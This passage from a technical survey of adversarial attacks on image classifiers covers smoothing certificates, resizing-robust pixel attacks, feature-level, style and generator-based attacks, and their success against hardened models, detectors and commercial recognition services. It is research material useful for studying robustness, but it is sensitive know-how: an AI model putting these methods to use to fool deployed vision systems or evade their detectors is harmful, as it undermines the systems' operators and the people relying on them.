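With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, the L2 radius is 0.58 at every image size, but the L-infinity radius is 2.7 levels at 32 × 32, 0.38 at 224 × 224 and 0.08 at 1024 × 1024. An 8-bit image cannot store a change of less than one level, so the guarantees at the two larger sizes cover no change. Guaranteeing 8 levels at 224 × 224 with the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of 5.2, more than five times the pixel range.

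Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the radius shrinks at least this fast for any continuous, symmetric noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each value. Their proof uses a perturbation that moves every value by the same small amount. Its effect depends on the sum of the noise over all the values, which approaches a normal distribution whichever noise of this kind the defender chose.

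The main objection is that larger images tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of it. If $\sigma$ could grow with $\sqrt{d}$ at the same accuracy, the L-infinity radius would stay constant. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this objection using the same small photographs at 8, 16 and 32 pixels per side, where the guarantees improved with resolution. But they called the comparison artificial, since people normally use larger images for harder tasks. Between 32 × 32 photographs and ImageNet at 224 × 224, the L-infinity guarantee fell by almost the factor of seven that the formula predicts.

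Kumar and colleagues recommended noise that adapts to each image. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that adaptive noise also suffers from high dimension. It instead adds noise in a lower-dimensional space that leaves out directions with little information but high vulnerability. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues (2021) in which even the L2 radius has a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is compatible with the constant L2 radius above, because the bound multiplies that factor by the radius of a ball containing a given share of the noise, and that radius grows as $\sqrt{d}$ if the noise per value is fixed.

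All these results limit what a defender can prove with smoothing. They do not show that an attack exists wherever the guarantee stops.

### From the classifier's input to the full photograph

A typical ImageNet classifier first shrinks every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, and most attacks change that small copy rather than the full-size photograph. Someone who wants to post an altered photograph online has to perturb the original in a way that still works after the picture is shrunk.

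Fine noise is often lost when a classifier shrinks an image. Suppose it shrinks an eight-pixel strip to four pixels by averaging pairs. A full-size zigzag of (4, −4, 4, −4, 4, −4, 4, −4) then averages to zero and has no effect. Designing the noise at the small size and enlarging it works better, but still weakens the noise. If the attacker enlarges the four-pixel zigzag (4, −4, 4, −4) by blending neighbouring values, it becomes (4, 2, −2, −2, 2, 2, −2, −4), and averaging pairs then gives (3, −2, 2, −3), whereas a uniform brightening would be unchanged after the same two steps.

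A white-box attacker can include the shrinking step in the gradient calculation, but trial-and-error attacks have no gradient and must search through far more values in a full-size image. *Creating High-Resolution Adversarial Images Against Convolutional Neural Networks with the Noise Blowing-Up* (Leprévost, Topal and Mancellari, 2023) describes an earlier test of an evolutionary attack, which repeatedly mutates and combines altered copies of an image. The attack worked at 224 × 224 but showed no convincing sign of success after 40 hours on any of ten full-size pictures.

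Their "noise blowing-up" method keeps the search at the small size:

1. Shrink the photograph to the classifier's input size.
2. Classify the small copy.
3. Attack the small copy with any existing method.
4. Subtract the clean small copy from the altered one, which leaves only the noise.
5. Enlarge the noise and add it to the original photograph.
6. Shrink the result again.
7. Check that the classifier still gives the wrong label.

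The group's earlier method enlarged the whole altered image, which blurred fine detail. Enlarging only the noise keeps the original's detail. The attack in step 3 continues until the classifier is more confident in the wrong label than the attacker needs, to allow for losses in resizing.

Leprévost and colleagues tested this with the evolutionary attack on the VGG-16 network, using ten pictures, ten runs per picture and pixel changes capped at 16 levels at the small size. Average confidence in the chosen wrong label fell from 0.55 before resizing to 0.47 after, but the network still gave that label in every case. They judged visual quality by zooming in on one picture and did not test human viewers.

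Their measurements also fit the square-root rule. On the 0–255 scale, the average L2 change was 9,803 for a 604 × 910 picture of a cheetah and 31,833 for a 2913 × 2462 picture of a lampshade. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives typical changes of 7.6 and 6.9 levels per value, so the lampshade had more than three times the L2 change but slightly weaker noise. Its noise was also coarser, because enlargement stretched each pixel of the small image over a patch of about 13 × 11 pixels.

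*The Noise Blowing-Up Strategy Creates High Quality High Resolution Adversarial Images* (Topal, Mancellari and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 100 pictures, seven attacks and ten classifiers. Targeted attacks succeeded 75% of the time and untargeted ones 64%. A slight modification, tried on the failed cases, raised success above 98.9%. *PoI+NBU* (Mancellari, Osman Topal and Leprévost, 2025) then combined the method with a strategy that selects pixels of interest. Pixel attacks can therefore work on full-size photographs, but they need a workaround.

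### Hardened models

The small-change formula also explains why hardened models require larger budgets. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. To lower that to 0.5, an attacker must raise the loss by about 0.59. If the absolute gradient entries add up to 100, a budget of 0.0059, or 1.5 levels, is enough. If hardening reduces that sum to 10, the attacker needs 15 levels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for small budgets, training on adversarial examples amounts to penalising the size of the gradient, so hardening should reduce that sum.

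Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, tested three hardened ImageNet classifiers with an L-infinity cap of 0.015, just under 4 levels. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks for testing such models. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly in 2022:

| Year of model | No attack | PGD, L-infinity cap of 0.015 | AutoAttack, same cap | PGD, L2 cap of 0.25 |
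|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 69.96% | 55.90% | 37.90% | 67.98% |
| 2020 | 74.82% | 62.72% | 46.96% | 72.68% |
| 2022 | 79.98% | 69.02% | 55.40% | 78.78% |

AutoAttack fooled the models on between 31% and 46% of the images they had classified correctly, so hardening does not force every successful attack to be visible. To fool the models on most of the remaining images, an attacker has to raise the pixel limit, which soon reaches the 6 to 9.5 levels at which the median participant in Sen and colleagues' study noticed broad changes to the panda.

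An attack's success depends on its method as well as its pixel budget. AutoAttack fooled more images than PGD under the same cap, and Shirian and Vadaei improved on other attacks by placing the noise better, without loosening the caps. Stronger hardening also has a limit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall rapidly while many adversarial examples were still undetectable to people.

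A pixel limit scales poorly here partly because the defence is good, and a stronger model should be harder to fool under any useful limit. The problem with a pixel limit is that raising it also allows more noise in smooth areas, where people see it most easily.

### One budget for different data sets and models

Tran and colleagues used caps of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1 on 32 × 32 photographs. For ImageNet they halved all three, following RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened models. Halving all three changed the norms' relative strength. Spread evenly, an L2 change of 0.5 moves each value in a 32 × 32 photograph by 2.3 levels, while a change of 0.25 moves each value in a 224 × 224 photograph by 0.16 levels, fourteen times less. Keeping the same typical change would have required an L2 cap of 3.5. The weak L2 results in the table therefore reflect a very small cap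 at least as much as robust models.

Attacks under the same pixel limit can be much easier on one dataset than on another, even when the images have almost the same number of values. Shafahi and colleagues compared handwritten digits enlarged to 56 × 56 (3,136 values) with colour photographs (3,072 values), with ten classes in each set. The photographs were much easier to attack at the same L2 distance, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs, whose classes vary more and whose neighbouring pixels are less alike.

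A feature budget may be no easier to reuse than a pixel budget. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the feature distance at which people noticed a change varied widely even within a single network and layer. A pixel budget at least has the same units everywhere, so a reader can convert it between image sizes with the square-root rule.

### Computing cost

Clipping takes little time compared with running a network. On an Nvidia V100 processor, Leprévost and colleagues timed a similar value-by-value operation, subtracting one 224 × 224 image from another, at 0.0002 seconds. Classifying an image with VGG-16 took about 0.036 seconds, roughly 180 times as long.

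A feature limit requires more runs of a network than a pixel limit. A separate reference model adds a run at every step, although if the target model is also the reference model, the run that computes the loss already provides the features. When a step breaks the limit, the attacker also has to find a pixel change that brings the features back within it, and each correction needs another gradient. Ten attack steps with five corrections each take 60 gradient calculations instead of 10. At 0.036 seconds per run, the 50 extra forward runs alone would add 1.8 seconds per image, or 25 hours for 50,000 images processed one at a time. Processing images in batches would reduce this considerably.

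Pixel attacks lose some of this advantage as they become more elaborate. The attack by Tran and colleagues chooses a norm for each pixel, which takes 17 extra optimisation rounds in each of up to 20 steps, or as many as 340 gradient calculations on top of PGD's 20. In a trial-and-error attack, the search can take nearly all the time. In tests by Leprévost and colleagues, the evolutionary attack on the small copies took an average of 3,510 seconds, while all the other steps of noise blowing-up took 0.15 seconds.

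Tuning adds to the computation a feature limit requires. An attacker can avoid the corrections by subtracting a penalty for feature change from the loss, but then has to tune the penalty's weight. The image changes too much if the weight is too small, and the attack fails if it is too large. Trying four weights at each of three layers means running the whole attack twelve times.

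## What happens when features are the target of the attack?

Older feature-based attacks target the network's internal features and still limit pixel changes. They fool more models and can work without class labels, but their noise is generally no harder to see.

### The objectives

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered a photograph so that a network's features for it resembled those of an unrelated photograph, the guide. With $x_g$ for the guide and $\phi_k$ for the features at layer $k$, the altered image $x'$ solves

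$$\min_{x'}\; \|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty < \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the pixel cap, which they usually set to 10 levels out of 255.

Two strips can have the same features even when their pixels are far apart. After the edge filter (−1, +1) and a ReLU, the original strip (100, 150, 200, 50) has features (50, 50, 0), and the guide strip (0, 58, 100, 20) has features (58, 42, 0). Changing the original by (−4, 4, −4, 4) gives (96, 154, 196, 54), whose features are also (58, 42, 0). Later layers would respond identically to the changed strip and the guide, although three of their four pixels differ by 96 levels.

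In real networks, an attack can bring an image's features close to the guide's. With pixel changes capped at 10 levels, Sabour and colleagues reduced the average distance to the guide's features to 12% of its original value in the last hidden layer of a network called CaffeNet, but only to 66% in the second convolutional layer. They also attacked 100 random pairs of photographs through the last hidden layer. CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's class in 95% of cases and never gave it the original's class, although the attack's objective contains no class label.

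This result also shows a risk in limiting features at the last hidden layer, and an early layer looks safer. If the limit at the last hidden layer allowed 12% of the original distance, the altered photograph would count as a close copy of the guide, even though it shows something else entirely. An attack that starts from the guide might never reach such an image, but the limit wouldn't rule it out.

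Feature Disruptive Attack needs no guide. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, compare each activation with the average across all filters at the same place in the image. They treat above-average activations as support for the network's current prediction, which they admit is only an approximation. The attack weakens these activations and strengthens the others:

$$\max_{x'}\; \sum_i \Big( \log\|\phi_i^{-}(x')\|_2 - \log\|\phi_i^{+}(x')\|_2 \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

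The sum runs over the network's layers. $\phi_i^{+}$ contains the activations in layer $i$ that were above average for the clean image, and $\phi_i^{-}$ contains those that were below average. Suppose three filters give 6, 1 and 2 at one place. The average is 3, so the 6 goes into the first group and the 1 and 2 into the second. The score is $\log(\sqrt{5}/6)$, or about −0.99. If the attack changes the activations to 2, 4 and 3, the groups stay the same and the score rises to $\log(5/2)$, or about 0.92.

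Intermediate Level Attack, or ILA, starts from an adversarial example that another attack has already produced. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, record how that example changes the features at one layer. Call this change $u$. They then return to the original image and look for a new perturbation that produces a larger feature change in roughly the same direction:

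$$\max_{x'}\; v \cdot u, \quad v = \phi(x') - \phi(x), \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The dot product rewards both length and alignment. If $u$ is (3, 4), a new change of (6, 8) scores 50, while (10, 0), which is equally long but points elsewhere, scores 30. A second version scores length and alignment separately, with a weight $\alpha$ on length:

$$\alpha\,\frac{\|v\|_2}{\|u\|_2} + \frac{v\cdot u}{\|v\|_2\,\|u\|_2}$$

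This version fooled other models slightly more often, but Huang and colleagues had to tune $\alpha$ for each one.

### Attacks without class labels

An objective without a class label also works on networks that don't classify. In 2019, Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioning system built on the Inception-v3 classifier. They created the altered images using only the ordinary classifier, although the captioner's copy had been through another two million training steps. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. With a cap of 8 levels, the results were:

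| Input to the captioner | CIDEr score |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 103.2 |
| PGD, two variants | 47.1 and 48.0 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 4.9 |
| White noise | 2.8 |

PGD had left the captioner plenty to work with, while Feature Disruptive Attack made the photographs almost as useless as noise.

For ordinary classification, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. With a cap of 4 levels, Feature Disruptive Attack fooled ResNet-152 on 97.7% of images, compared with 99.5% for standard PGD. On Inception-v3 it did slightly better than standard PGD, 99.8% to 99.2%. On one hardened model with a cap of 8, it fooled the model on 80.0% of images, compared with 87.2% for the best PGD variant. However, the mistakes it caused were more severe. On Inception-v3, the originally predicted label fell to an average rank of 669 among roughly 1,000 classes, compared with 525 under standard PGD.

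Some feature attacks still need a label. ILA, for example, takes its direction from an earlier attack that usually relies on one.

### Transfer between models

Attacks on the final loss often work poorly on a different model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran BIM on a ResNet-50 classifier with pixel changes capped at 16/255. The resulting images fooled that classifier 99.6% of the time, but fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, only 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer only 7.5%. Feature attacks rest on the idea that networks trained for similar tasks share many intermediate features even when their final layers differ, so damage to those features should carry over.

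In 2016, Sabour and colleagues found that, on average, 54% of the images they made using one network also fooled others, though the other networks usually didn't choose the guide image's class.

In 2019, Huang and colleagues made transfer the goal. They attacked a ResNet18 that classified small colour photographs, then tested the resulting images on a DenseNet121 that was 95.6% accurate on clean photographs. Twenty rounds of BIM reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. Ten rounds of BIM followed by ten of ILA, under the same cap, reduced it to 27.7%. Transfer improved with the depth of the layer chosen for ILA up to a point, then declined. They could choose a good layer without access to the target model. For each candidate layer, they compared the size of the feature change from ILA with that from BIM throughout the network. The latest layer to show a clear peak was usually close to the best.

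A large feature change isn't sufficient, though. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, held the direction fixed and found that larger changes did more damage to both the source model and the target. But ILA's changes drifted away from the original direction, and this drift cost it some of the benefit. Their alternative, ILPD, splits the source model into an early part $h$ and a late part $g$:

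$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\Big(g\big(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,[\,h(x+\delta) - h(x)\,]\big),\, y\Big)$$

With $\gamma = 10$, the late part receives only a tenth of the feature change during the attack, so the attack has to find a direction that raises the loss even at that strength. The finished image then produces the full change. In one comparison, ILPD changed the features less than ILA did but led to a higher loss on the target model (4.54 against 4.08).

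In 2023, Li and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to attack 13 other ImageNet models, with pixel changes capped at 8/255. BIM succeeded 22.4% of the time on average, an improved version of ILA 47.0%, and ILPD 57.1%. ILPD's success rate varied widely, from 20.4% on a vision transformer to 90.7% on a DenseNet-121. On four hardened models, ILPD averaged 24.7% and BIM 10.6%, but most of that gain came from two of the four. On the hardened ResNet-50, ILPD did only slightly better than BIM, at 11.4% compared with 9.1%.

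More recent work concentrates on which features to damage. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, introduced SAFER, which works as follows:

1. Make 30 distorted copies of the image. In each copy, replace about a tenth of its blocks with blocks from pictures of other classes, then mix the copy's frequency pattern with a rotated version of itself.
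2. For each copy, use the correct label to compute a gradient with respect to the features at a middle layer.
3. Average the gradients to get a weight for each feature. Features that matter across many distorted copies receive large weights, while those that matter only by accident tend to cancel out.
4. Change the original image, within the pixel cap, to reduce the weighted sum of its features.

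Luo, Ge and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with a cap of 16 levels and tested the images on other models. The baseline was BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next:

| Target model | Baseline | SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 42.4% | 87.2% |
| Swin-T, a vision transformer | 20.4% | 59.0% |
| DeiT-B, a vision transformer | 13.0% | 43.8% |
| Three hardened models | 7.7–15.9% | 31.5–51.2% |

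Most of the improvement comes from attacking weighted features in general, since three earlier attacks of this kind had already reached 83% to 84% on Inception-v4. SAFER did slightly worse than the baseline on the source model, Inception-v3 (97.8% against 100%), but much better on other models.

Attacks can also transfer without targeting features. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and sorted them into six families, one of which covers changes to the objective, mostly feature-based. They found that some published methods don't beat established baselines under equal conditions, so results from a paper's own selection of competing methods deserve some caution. In their tests, GRA, which changes how the attack calculates its gradients, fooled the vision transformer 46.3% of the time with a cap of 16/255, compared with 14.5% for BIM with momentum.

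### Visibility under the same cap

Targeting features can make better use of a pixel budget, but these objectives don't favour changes that people wouldn't notice. Sabour and colleagues varied the photograph, the guide and the layer, and reported that only the pixel cap affected how visible the noise was. When their method worked poorly on some low-resolution or hand-drawn images, they had to raise the cap until traces of the guide were visible.

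Huang and colleagues argued that an attack could greatly enlarge the feature change without making the image look any different. They assumed that the pixel norm measures how visible a change is, but the experiment by Sen and colleagues contradicts this. Switching to a feature target could therefore make the noise either more or less noticeable.

In practice, transfer attacks tend to use generous caps. Wang and colleagues describe 16/255 as common practice, and SAFER uses the same amount. That is well above the point at which the median participant in Sen and colleagues' study noticed broad changes to the panda. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports what a larger cap buys a conventional attack that transfers from a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet-121:

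| Pixel cap | Transfer success | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5.2% | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 15.4% | 0.79 |
| 16/255 | 43.4% | 0.60 |

A stronger transfer attack can produce a less distorted image because it needs a smaller cap for the same success rate. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) tested nine attack variants at caps from 2/255 to 32/255 and found that, at equal success rates, the stronger attacks tended to distort images less. At a success rate of about 63%, LPIPS ranged from 0.042 for one of the paper's variants to 0.320 for PS Attack, a competing method. By the same logic, someone using SAFER could lower the cap and still match the baseline's success rate. The feature target would reduce distortion only if the attacker chose to lower the cap in this way.

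A tight limit on feature changes would forbid the change that Feature Disruptive Attack seeks. That attack pushed the last hidden features of ResNet-152 to a cosine distance of 0.81 from the originals, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for three PGD variants under the same cap on pixel changes. (Cosine distance is 0 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.) Li and colleagues' results leave some room for compromise, because a well-chosen direction can do more damage with a smaller change. But an attack that must keep intermediate features almost fixed loses much of what helps feature attacks transfer.

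### Disturbing features while protecting coarse content

One way around this conflict is to disturb one set of values and protect another. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, push an image's high-level features away from the original's while holding its coarse appearance nearly constant. Their attack minimises

$$\lambda\,\|\mathrm{low}(x') - \mathrm{low}(x)\|_1 + \Big[a\,s(x',x) - b\,\min_j s(x',x_j)\Big]_+$$

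The similarity $s$ is the cosine similarity between two images' features, so 1 means they point in the same direction. The second term pushes $x'$ away from its original and towards the least similar of the other images $x_j$ in the batch, without using a label. The brackets replace negative values with zero. The weight $a$ shrinks as $x'$ moves away from the original and reaches zero at a similarity of 0.2, which prevents the attack from adding unnecessary noise. The weight $b$ similarly shrinks as $x'$ approaches the other image.

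The first term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises changes to the coarse picture. The function $\mathrm{low}$ removes fine detail using a Haar wavelet. In one dimension, this replaces both pixels in each neighbouring pair with their average, so the strip (100, 150, 200, 50) becomes (125, 125, 125, 125). Adding the zigzag (4, −4, 4, −4) leaves those averages unchanged and gives a penalty of zero, while adding the uniform brightening (4, 4, 4, 4) gives a penalty of 16. The edge filter, by contrast, responds to the zigzag but not to the brightening.

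In the main tests, this penalty replaced a pixel cap. Like a feature limit, it restricts values computed from the image, but it uses fixed averages instead of learned features and discourages large changes without forbidding them.

Luo, Lin and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-50 in 2022. They measured image quality partly with FID, which compares the overall distribution of Inception-v3 features in the original and altered sets. Lower values are better in every column except success:

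| Attack on ImageNet | Success | Largest pixel change (0–1 scale) | FID | Low-frequency change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.98% | 0.03 | 51.92 | 11.18 |
| PGD | 99.98% | 0.03 | 45.51 | 17.41 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 99.27% | 0.04 | 12.14 | 0.67 |
| PerC-AL, a colour-based attack | 98.78% | 0.12 | 11.56 | 1.59 |
| Feature term alone | 98.56% | 0.01 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| Feature term and low-frequency penalty | 98.01% | 0.01 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

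The feature term alone accounts for most of the improvement in FID. Some of that improvement probably comes from stopping early. BIM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and their objectives didn't favor smaller changes, while the new attack's largest change was about a third of that. A fairer test would have capped BIM at 2/255 or 3/255.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on the measure. The new attack did best in the low-frequency column, but it was designed to preserve low-frequency content, so that result is little evidence of how visible its changes are. PerC-AL, which minimises colour difference, did best on that measure, with 90.6 against 124.3 for the new attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack had the smallest L2 change. FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether a viewer would notice the noise in a particular photograph, and Luo, Lin and colleagues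 report no test with human viewers.

As the zigzag illustrates, the penalty also doesn't account for masking. It is no higher for fine grain in a clear sky than for fine grain in gravel, where the texture hides it. In the examples that Luo, Lin and colleagues show, the noise gathers around edges and in complex textures, but the penalty alone doesn't guarantee this.

The transfer tests used a pixel cap again. In 2022, with a cap of 8/255, adversarial images made using a ResNet-152 fooled Tencent's online recognition service 38.0% of the time, Baidu's 36.6% and Microsoft's 18.7%. The three rival attacks tested fooled these services less often. Transfer between data sets was much weaker. With a cap of 10/255, perturbations made using a small network trained on ten classes of tiny photographs fooled an ImageNet ResNet-18 on 17.7% of images, compared with 9.2% for random noise.

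## How can an attack change style or generated features instead of pixels?

An attack can edit an image's features and then build a new image from them. Very different images can share the same features, so the attacker needs a second network, called a decoder, to produce one image that matches the edited features. The new image's pixels may differ greatly from the original's.

### The style attack

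The attack in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) is based on style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of values called a channel. Style-transfer methods treat a channel's mean and standard deviation as style, and the pattern of high and low values within it as content. The attack changes the mean and standard deviation but keeps the pattern.

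Let $B_{hwc}$ be the value at row $h$ and column $w$ of channel $c$, and let $\mu_c$ be that channel's mean. The attack replaces each value with

$$B'_{hwc} = e^{\tau^{\sigma}_c}\,(B_{hwc}-\mu_c) + e^{\tau^{\mu}_c}\,\mu_c, \qquad |\tau^{\sigma}_c| \le \varepsilon,\quad |\tau^{\mu}_c| \le \varepsilon$$

The first factor scales the channel's standard deviation and the second scales its mean. For untargeted attacks $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 1.5$, so each factor must lie between 2/3 and 1.5. For targeted attacks it is $\ln 2$, so the range is 1/2 to 2.

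A channel with the values (4, 8, 8, 4) has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. If the attack makes the largest changes allowed, multiplying the standard deviation by 1.5 and the mean by 2/3, the standard deviation becomes 3, the mean becomes 4, and the channel becomes (1, 7, 7, 1). The content stays the same in the sense that subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (−1, 1, 1, −1) both before and after the attack.

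On ImageNet photographs, the attack runs as follows:

1. Pass the photograph through the encoder, which consists of the early layers of a VGG-19 network up to one called relu4_1.
2. Compute each channel's mean and standard deviation, and scale them by the current factors.
3. Decode the altered channels into an image.
4. Give that image to the target model and compute its loss.
5. Pass the image through the encoder again and measure how far its features are from the ones the attack asked for. This distance is the content loss.
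6. Adjust the factors to fool the target model while keeping the content loss low, then repeat.

VGG-19 has 512 channels at that layer, so the attack searches over 1,024 numbers, two per channel, instead of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 photograph. It uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, because sign-only steps like those in PGD produced a large content loss.

Xu and colleagues trained the decoder on pairs of photographs from the same class. They gave it the content of one photograph combined with the channel means and deviations of the other, and trained it to produce an image that matched both. They assumed that two photographs of the same class differ only in style. Two dogs in different poses plainly violate this assumption, but the decoder receives only the means and deviations from the second photograph, and these contain little information about pose.

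The means mostly controlled the background and overall colour tone, and the deviations controlled object shape and relative colour. Attacks through a shallow encoder mainly changed colours, while attacks through deeper encoders also changed outlines and textures.

The cap on the factors limits only the features that go into the decoder. If the decoder reconstructs them inaccurately, the finished image can have features outside the cap. The content loss discourages this but doesn't prevent it.

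### Tests against hardened models and detectors

The published version, *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* (2021), reports how often several hardened models still gave the correct label. The "decoder only" column is a control, in which the photograph goes through the encoder and decoder with no change to its style:

| Model and attack type | No attack | PGD | Decoder only | Style attack |
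|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, feature denoising, untargeted | 61.25% | 12.50% | 64.00% | 1.25% |
| ImageNet, feature denoising, targeted | 61.25% | 42.60% | 64.68% | 11.41% |
| Small colour photographs, PGD training | 77.84% | 41.43% | 77.35% | 7.05% |
| Small colour photographs, TRADES | 84.97% | 54.02% | 84.01% | 8.64% |
| House-number digits, domain adaptation | 84.84% | 52.84% | 84.81% | 2.56% |

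Feature denoising adds filters inside the network that smooth its activations, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. In every row, passing the photographs through the decoder without changing their style lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point or raises it slightly. The errors therefore come from the style changes rather than from damage done by the decoder.

The comparison with PGD, by contrast, is weak evidence about which attack searches better. In the untargeted ImageNet test, PGD moved pixels by at most 3% of their range, the kind of change the model had trained on, while the style attack had no such cap.

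Retraining showed how separate the two kinds of change are. With a small classifier, the ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues compared ordinary training with training on each kind of attack:

| Training | Style attack success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99.6% |
| On PGD examples | 94.0% | 44.2% |
| On style examples | 73.3% | 92.7% |

Each kind of training helped mainly against its own attack, and training on style examples helped less. A deeper network lowered the style attack's success rate to 66.4%. Xu and colleagues called the study preliminary and left open whether style changes are inherently harder to defend against.

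In the same tests, Xu and colleagues found that detectors built for pixel noise also missed most style examples. One detector adds random noise to an image and measures how the last hidden layer responds. On small photographs, it caught 99.61% of PGD examples but only 0.04% of style examples. On ImageNet, it flagged 25.30% of style examples, but it also flagged 19.20% of untouched photographs. A second detector compares an image's features with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. On a ResNet-18, it caught only 5.42% of style examples and 11.32% of PGD examples.

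The attack also transferred fairly well to four other models. In a conference poster, Xu and colleagues report success rates of 48% to 68% on these models, compared with 30% to 62% for PGD.

### How much the decoder changes by itself

The four example photographs in the 2021 paper have peak pixel changes of 121, 149, 183 and 192 levels out of 255. Their L2 changes range from 20.75 to 28.55, which at 224 × 224 is a root-mean-square change of about 14 to 19 levels per color value. A cap of 8/255 would rule out all four. Yet when people were shown a real image paired with one from the attack, they picked the attack's image as the real one 41.9% of the time.

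It would be natural to credit those large numbers to the change of style. An appendix to the 2020 version shows otherwise. For untargeted attacks on the hardened ImageNet model, it gives these distances from the original photographs:

| Images | L-infinity (0–1 scale) | L2 in pixels | L2 in normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.03 | 9.24 | 227 |
| Decoder only | 0.88 | 44.67 | 214 |
| Style attack | 0.86 | 54.89 | 236 |

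The decoder alone produces all of the peak change and an L2 distance about four-fifths as large as the attack's. At 224 × 224, its distance of 44.67 is equivalent to changing each value by 29 levels, before the attack has changed any style. The control therefore shows that the decoder alters the picture but doesn't fool the classifier by itself. These distances are also about twice those of the four example photographs, so the examples show smaller changes than is typical.

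The last column measures how well the content survived. Xu and colleagues note that the style attack moves images about as far in feature space as PGD does, but they compute this distance after subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes the statistics the attack changes. Most of the content loss again comes from the decoder.

### Moving the code of a generator

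A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, its code, into a picture. An attack can leave the pixels alone and adjust the code. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *HRFA*, used generators of this kind to attack images as large as 1024 × 1024. With $g$ for the generator and $z$ for the code, their High-Resolution Feature-based Attack minimises

$$\|g(z) - x\|_2 + \lambda\,L_{\text{net}}(g(z))$$

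The first term keeps the picture close to the original photograph $x$. The second is low when the target model is wrong; for a classifier, it is the model's confidence in the correct label. The attack starts by searching for a code that reproduces the photograph, using only the first term. It then adds the second term and adjusts the code until the model fails.

The first term is an ordinary L2 pixel distance, used as a penalty instead of a cap, but the attack can only reach pictures that the generator can produce. Suppose a toy generator has a code of two numbers, $b$ and $c$, and produces the strip $(b-c,\ b+c,\ b+c,\ b-c)$. Its closest match to (100, 150, 200, 50) uses $b=125$ and $c=50$, which gives (75, 175, 175, 75), so every pixel is off by 25 before the attack begins. Raising $c$ by 4 changes all four pixels at once. No change to the code can add the zigzag (4, −4, 4, −4), because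 the two middle pixels always move together.

The lack of a zigzag pattern helps the attacker because many defences work by removing fine noise. In 2020, Ye and colleagues smoothed their altered images with a mean filter before classification. The images still fooled a ResNet-152 100% of the time, compared with 76.6% for PGD. After JPEG compression, the rates were 99.95% and 57.29%, although on a DenseNet the two attacks tied at about 92%.

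Those classification tests avoided the hard part of the method, which is reconstructing a real picture, because they started from pictures that the generator, BigGAN, had made itself. They also covered only goldfinches and bald eagles, which BigGAN generates well. A second test used 3,000 real portraits at 1024 × 1024 and the generator StyleGAN. The goal was to make a face-recognition network treat a portrait and its altered copy as two different people. SSIM averaged 0.757 for HRFA, including any reconstruction error, and 0.465 for PGD. HRFA clearly improved on PGD's poor score but remained well below 1, the score for an unchanged picture.

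A generator builds its picture over many layers, and an attack can step in partway. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, split the decoder into an early part $D_1$ and a late part $D_2$ and added a change $p$ between them:

$$\min_p\; \text{distance}(x, x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x = D_2(D_1(z_0)+p), \quad x \text{ misclassified}$$

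The formula allows $p$ to be added at the very start, which changes the code, or at the very end, which changes the pixels. In one example, a change after the first layer turned a bird entirely black, while a change after the third was almost pixel noise. The final attack adds $p$ after the second layer, where the changes included a longer beak and lighter grass.

To make a classifier call a dog "broccoli", the search starts with a picture of broccoli and moves step by step towards the picture of the dog. Whenever a step would restore the correct label, the algorithm halves the step until the label is wrong again. The result always fools the classifier, but how close it can get to the dog isn't known in advance.

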